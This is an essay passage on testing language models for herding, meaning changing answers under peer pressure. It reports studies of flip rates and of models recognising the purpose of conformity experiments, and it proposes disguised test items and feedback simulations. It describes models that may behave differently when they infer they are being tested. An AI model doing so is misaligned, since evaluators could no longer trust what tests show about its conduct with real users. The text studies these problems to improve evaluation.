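A model that infers the purpose of a test may respond differently than it would to a real user. The best-developed version of this objection concerns a study by Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*.

They had GPT-4o mini answer multiple-choice questions alone, then again after reading other agents' answers. Like Naphade, they measured the flip rate. Across six sets of questions, a single peer that gave the model's second choice changed 48% of its answers, while a peer that gave its least likely choice changed 29%. They also compared ways of presenting several peers' answers. On factual questions, the flip rate was 21% or 22% whether the prompt gave a count, a percentage, a list of names or each peer's answer separately. Adding reasons raised it to 30%. Listing the disagreeing peers first also increased flipping.

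The flip rate counts good changes as well as bad ones, so it can make groups that reach the right answer more often look more prone to herding. In another experiment, groups of five GPT-4o mini agents answered 500 hard questions and then saw each other's answers. When the peers gave reasons, were described as having graduate degrees and disagreed first, agents changed 63% of their answers, and the whole group agreed on the right answer 29% of the time. With less persuasive peers, agents changed only 36% of their answers. These groups were unanimous more often, 69% of the time compared with 54%, but they agreed on the right answer only 16% of the time.

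A different problem is that models may recognise the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 language-model simulations of social behaviour. The researchers showed six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the instructions from these studies and asked what each study was about. The models identified the experiment 65% of the time overall, and 84% of the time for studies of conformity and peer influence. In a pilot with 39 papers and older models, the overall figure was 51%.

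The researchers then reran part of Cho and colleagues' study with the same model, on 2,152 questions from two of the six sets. This time the model had to infer its peers' opinions from four turns of conversation with them, whereas the original prompt had stated those opinions. Herding shrank, and disappeared in some configurations. The odds of a flip were about 1.5 times as high in the original design, which is the difference between, say, a 40% and a 30% chance of flipping. *The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that the original effect was probably an artefact of the method rather than a realistic simulation of people.

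The rerun does not fully support that conclusion. Conversation made the experiment harder to recognise, but it may also have made the peers' opinions less clear, which should make them less persuasive. The researchers separated these effects only in a different experiment, on friendships among three agents. In that experiment, hiding the purpose reduced the expected pattern by 26 percentage points, while adding interaction alone made almost no difference.

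Cho and colleagues had acknowledged some of the limits. Their agents had no memory and all ran on the same model, and the study used fixed descriptions instead of letting trust develop between agents.

The objection about interaction matters little for search. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies of how groups of machines behave, as opposed to how people behave. In actual use, an answering system also reads people's opinions as text, sometimes with a vote count attached, and never interacts with the people who wrote them.

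A bigger worry is that a model might recognise a test about copied sources and check origins more carefully than it would for a gardener. Even if a model can identify the experiment when asked, it may not have done so while answering, but testers can look for signs that it did. They can write the items as ordinary requests, scatter them among unrelated questions, and ask the model in a separate session what each prompt was for. They can then compare herding rates on the items it did and didn't recognise.

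Disguising the items makes the benchmark less exact, because an ordinary gardening page wouldn't list a figure such as 70% for its test's accuracy. Shao and colleagues' cases, which spell out every probability, measure whether a model can allow for copying, while disguised items measure whether it does so without prompting. A model that passes the first test and fails the second may need only a better description of its sources.

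### Letting the answers feed back

A system that handles fixed documents well could still lock in an error once its own answers join the evidence. To test this, researchers could adapt the parallel worlds that Hashemi and colleagues built for songs:

1. Copy the same collection of pages into many separate worlds.
2. Plant an early claim that is false in a third of the worlds and true in another third. Plant nothing in the rest.
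3. In each round, ask the question in several wordings, publish some of the answers as new pages and update the popularity counts.
4. At fixed intervals, add the result of a new independent test to every world.

For an independent baseline, the same system answers from the original pages and the new tests, without any counts or pages made from its answers.

A world has recovered if the system is right about as often in the last rounds as it is in the baseline. Unlike a choice of songs, a factual question has a right answer, so testers can also see whether the baseline itself is wrong. The worlds with a true claim serve as a check, because a system that abandons true claims as readily as false ones is unstable rather than good at correcting errors. KL divergence and unpredictability would show whether the worlds drift in the same direction or in directions that depend on luck.

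The fourth step is easy to leave out, but without new evidence a system has little basis for correcting a false claim. Varying how often new tests arrive would show how much evidence a correction takes.

The number of worlds matters more than the number of questions asked in each, because answers within a world influence each other. If one system locks in the false claim in 20% of worlds and another does so in 50%, detecting the difference takes about 36 worlds with the false claim for each system.

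The result also depends on a guess about how many AI answers people publish. Such a test can show that a system locks in errors at a given rate of publication, but not that the real web has reached that rate.

### From test scores to real users

Testers measure a herding rate on items they chose. To estimate how many users get a bad answer, they also need to know how often most of the sources retrieved for a real question repeat a copied claim that better evidence contradicts. They could estimate this by sampling real questions from a live system and tracing the retrieved claims back to their origins. The audits of deployed products have not included this step.

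The share of questions on which the majority of sources is copied and wrong can determine whether a fix is worth making. Suppose this share is 3%, and the system wrongly follows the majority on 60% of these questions, making 1.8% of all answers wrong. A new instruction cuts the herding rate from 60% to 20%, which removes 1.2 percentage points of error. But it also raises the contrarian rate on the other 97% of questions from 1% to 3%, which adds 1.9 points. The instruction would be worth using only if copied, wrong majorities came up in more than about 5% of questions.
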